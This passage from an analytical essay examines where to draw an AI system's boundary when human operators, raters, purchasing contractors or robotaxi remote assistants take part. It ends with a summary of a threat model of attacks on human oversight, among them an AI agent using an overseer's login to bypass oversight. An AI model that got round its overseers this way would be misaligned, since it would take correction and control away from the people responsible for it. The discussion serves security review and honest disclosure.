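| Function | Inside: risky commands need consent, and the company can redesign the job | Outside: the model works without any further ratings | Inside: a change delivers nothing until the engineer accepts it |
| Control | Inside: the command waits for an answer | Outside: a rater cannot stop or correct the released model | Inside: the engineer can block a release and rewrite the instructions |
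| Information | Undecided: little passes through the prompt, but a narrow channel can lie inside a system | Outside: the old choices add nothing to what the weights and the input already determine | Inside for written instructions, undecided for an approval without comment |
| Accountability | Inside: the job includes a duty to approve or refuse | Outside: the duty ended with the ratings | Inside: the job includes reviewing changes and maintaining the instructions |
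| What would change the result | Auto mode, or a standing permission | A boundary around the whole training cycle | Automatic approval of changes, or the function "propose code" |

The tests disagree less here than earlier because the table holds the function and the period constant. The remaining disagreements don't contradict the table. Sutton and Barto's rule puts Ana in the environment of a single decision-maker, and the EU's AI Act leaves all three roles outside the system because of how it defines a legal term.

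Three tests place Ana inside the system and one is undecided, but counting the cells as votes would be a mistake because the three results are not independent. Her company's choice of Manual mode makes her necessary to the function, gives her control over the command and creates her duty. If the company changes the setting and rewrites her job description to match, all three results can change together.

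### Three policies for conflicting results

An organisation needs different boundaries for different purposes because each purpose involves different people. A single boundary would keep its figures comparable from year to year and stop anyone from moving a worker in or out to improve a particular figure, but it would not suit every inquiry. The ticket company can't redesign its prompts without studying Ana, and the AI developer can't find out why the model tends to go ahead without checking unless it looks at how raters judged outputs that did this. A boundary wide enough for both inquiries would put the raters into every weekly test at the ticket company, although no weekly test could involve them. A company that includes Ana in its safety tests must also still use the AI Act's machine-only definition to work out its legal duties.

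A separate boundary for each purpose avoids these problems and fits the way liability, blame and explanation can lead to different people after one accident. But it also lets a company choose the boundary after seeing the result. In its annual report, the ticket company could credit "our AI system" with stopping fourteen destructive commands, all of which Ana refused. In its accident report for the same year, it could attribute the lost orders to "operator error". Each statement would be defensible under some published definition, but together they would mislead readers.

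The third policy is to use the widest boundary that any test supports. This is the cautious choice for someone looking for hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues showed when they drew their boundary around a whole company. But as a rule for every case, the policy has no obvious stopping point. The measures of Krakauer and colleagues never fall as a system grows, and Naikar and colleagues' example would include even a coworker who mentions a blocked road. A wide boundary can also make the machine look better than it is, because a company can then report the work of everyone inside the boundary as the system's performance.

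The second policy is the best of the three if the organisation fixes each boundary before it knows the result and keeps the same boundary for everything it claims about one figure. If contractors' work counts towards a success rate, the contractors must also appear in the description of how the service works, in its costs and in any account of its failures. The widest boundary is still useful as a starting list of people to consider including.

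### Nate's purchasing assistants

Prosecutors in New York have accused Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, of hiding such contractors. The app offered to complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced securities and wire fraud charges against him (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that the app could buy things online "without human intervention", except in some "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million partly on such claims.

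The prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors known as "purchasing assistants" allegedly completed the orders by hand at a call centre in the Philippines. The company had a dashboard that showed the automation rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, told employees not to disclose the rate and called the data a trade secret.

If the allegations are true, no disagreement between the tests could excuse the claim. The function was to complete a purchase, and that required the contractors. An order waited until one of them entered it, they handled the customer's details, and entering orders was their job. Someone could still define "the AI system" as only the machines, but under that definition the AI system was not buying the shoes.

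Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's note on the case, adds that Saniger allegedly claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 percent. A figure like that could be accurate for an app and its contractors together even if the software alone completes no transactions. In a parallel civil suit, the US Securities and Exchange Commission disputes even the combined figure, alleging that Nate completed a smaller share of transactions than investors were told (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*).

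After a news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, Saniger allegedly replied that the company used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labelling, training and completing edge cases. That phrase covers both people who label data for a future model and people who complete a customer's current order. Recording the function and period of the human work would separate these roles, and counting the edge cases would show that they made up nearly all orders, since the automation rate was near zero.

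Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the law presumes him innocent. According to Quinn Emanuel, both cases were at an early stage as of June 2026. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was scheduled for 5 November 2026. The firm describes the criminal case as the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so a verdict would show how far courts accept the government's approach.

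### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles openly employ people to help the vehicles. When a vehicle meets something unusual, such as a road closure, it can send a request to an office where a person looks at the scene and gives advice. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies fourteen questions about this work, including how often it happens.

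All seven replied that their software does the driving. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, said its staff can only advise. If nobody responds, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway. Waymo said its staff answer specific questions, usually within seconds, while the car keeps making its own decisions and often settles the matter before the answer arrives. Tesla's staff have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a stuck vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

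Baum and Laux's roles fit some of this work. May Mobility's staff can approve a plan that takes the car outside its pre-approved behaviour, so they seem to act as a gate for that plan. An adviser whose input the software need not follow is neither a gate nor a switch, because the car can proceed without the advice and the adviser can't override the car. Information from the adviser can still change what the car does, so a control test may leave this person out while a trace of the information includes them.

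Some of the replies appear to put the staff on both sides of the boundary. Motional calls remote assistance part of its "overall system architecture" but gives the driving software full responsibility. Tesla says its staff play a critical part in supporting safety, but also that it designed the software to drive safely without them. These statements are compatible if they concern two functions, since a car may be able to avoid collisions without remote staff and still need them to finish its trips. Zoox's practice is good evidence that cars need staff to finish trips, because the company may reduce the number of available robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy. By the function rule of Kroes and colleagues, these people are part of a system for carrying passengers, even if they are outside a system for avoiding collisions.

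How much the service depends on remote staff is unknown. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, but the total number of interactions can't be calculated from these percentages.

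Waymo's staffing figures don't settle it either. The company said in February that about 70 agents were on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that completed over 400,000 paid trips a week. That is 11,760 agent-hours a week, with about 34 trips for each agent-hour. If an answer takes thirty seconds, an agent could give at most 120 in an hour, so the figures are consistent with anything from almost no answers to about three and a half per trip.

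Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its driving system performs, partly because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. It also argued that publishing the number would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. Both claims could be true, but if competitors could learn that much from the number, it is harder to accept that the public could learn nothing from it. Waymo could partly address its first objection by publishing how many answers changed what a car did.

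The missing figure matters because of the safety record Waymo reports in the same letter. Over 127 million miles, its driving technology, which it calls the "Driver", was involved in 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The cars had remote assistance available, so the record covers the technology and the agents together. The agents may have contributed little, since they don't steer or brake. But Waymo credits the technology with the whole result and withholds a number that would help outsiders check that claim.

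A description of a system can also omit people because of who employs them. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where vendor companies help supervise them, whereas Aurora's are employees who can receive bonuses and shares. The function, control and information tests give the same result whoever employs the agent. Who the employer is may affect who owes compensation after an accident, but it is not a reason to leave the agent out of a description of how a company's cars work.

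Unlike Nate as prosecutors describe it, these companies acknowledge that the staff exist and explain what they do, so the dispute is about how much the staff contribute. That dispute was unresolved on 31 March 2026, when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and said he was working on a bill to set standards for remote staff and require reporting.

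### Testing the machine without its people

A company can also make the opposite mistake of leaving people who do part of the work out of a test. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. But a federal investigation, cited by Markey's office, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A test of the software alone could not have revealed this failure, because it began with a person's answer, and a test of the assistant alone would have revealed the wrong answer but not that the car would act on it.

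Suppose a tester presents a car with 1,000 blocked roads. Alone, the software finds a way past 900 and stops safely at the other 100. With human assistants, it gets past 95 of those 100, but at one of them it passes a school bus illegally. As this invented example shows, a test without people can understate what a service achieves and miss a new kind of accident. The tester needs at least three conditions: nobody answers, somebody answers correctly, and somebody answers wrongly. The first shows what the machine can do alone, and the third shows whether it rejects bad advice.

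The same conditions would work at the ticket company, with a script that leaves the agent's prompts unanswered, answers them correctly, or approves everything.

An attacker may also prefer to target the people overseeing an AI system. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight adds to a system's attack surface, the points where someone could try to break in or do damage. Their threat model, a structured search for such points, treats oversight like a computer application. The application includes the overseers, the AI system and the software the overseers use to monitor it, while users, management and any outside advisory board are external.

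An attacker might impersonate overseers, bribe or threaten them, mislead them about what the AI is doing, or cut off their access to it. Each attack undermines one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, such as the power to intervene. Ditz and colleagues also consider an AI agent that uses an overseer's login, which would let it bypass oversight.

The analysis is deliberately abstract, so it can't show how common such attacks are or which would succeed at a particular company. But it gives a strong reason to include Ana in a security review, even if she contributes almost no information about which commands are dangerous. Whoever controls her account can approve anything she could, and the log will show her name. An investigator therefore has to establish that she gave an approval before holding her accountable for it.

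A security boundary may not suit other purposes. Ditz and colleagues put managers outside theirs, but still list managers' access to the oversight system as a possible way in for an attacker. An inquiry into the lost ticket orders would have to include the managers, because they decided how many prompts Ana had to answer and who would tell her about the new servers.
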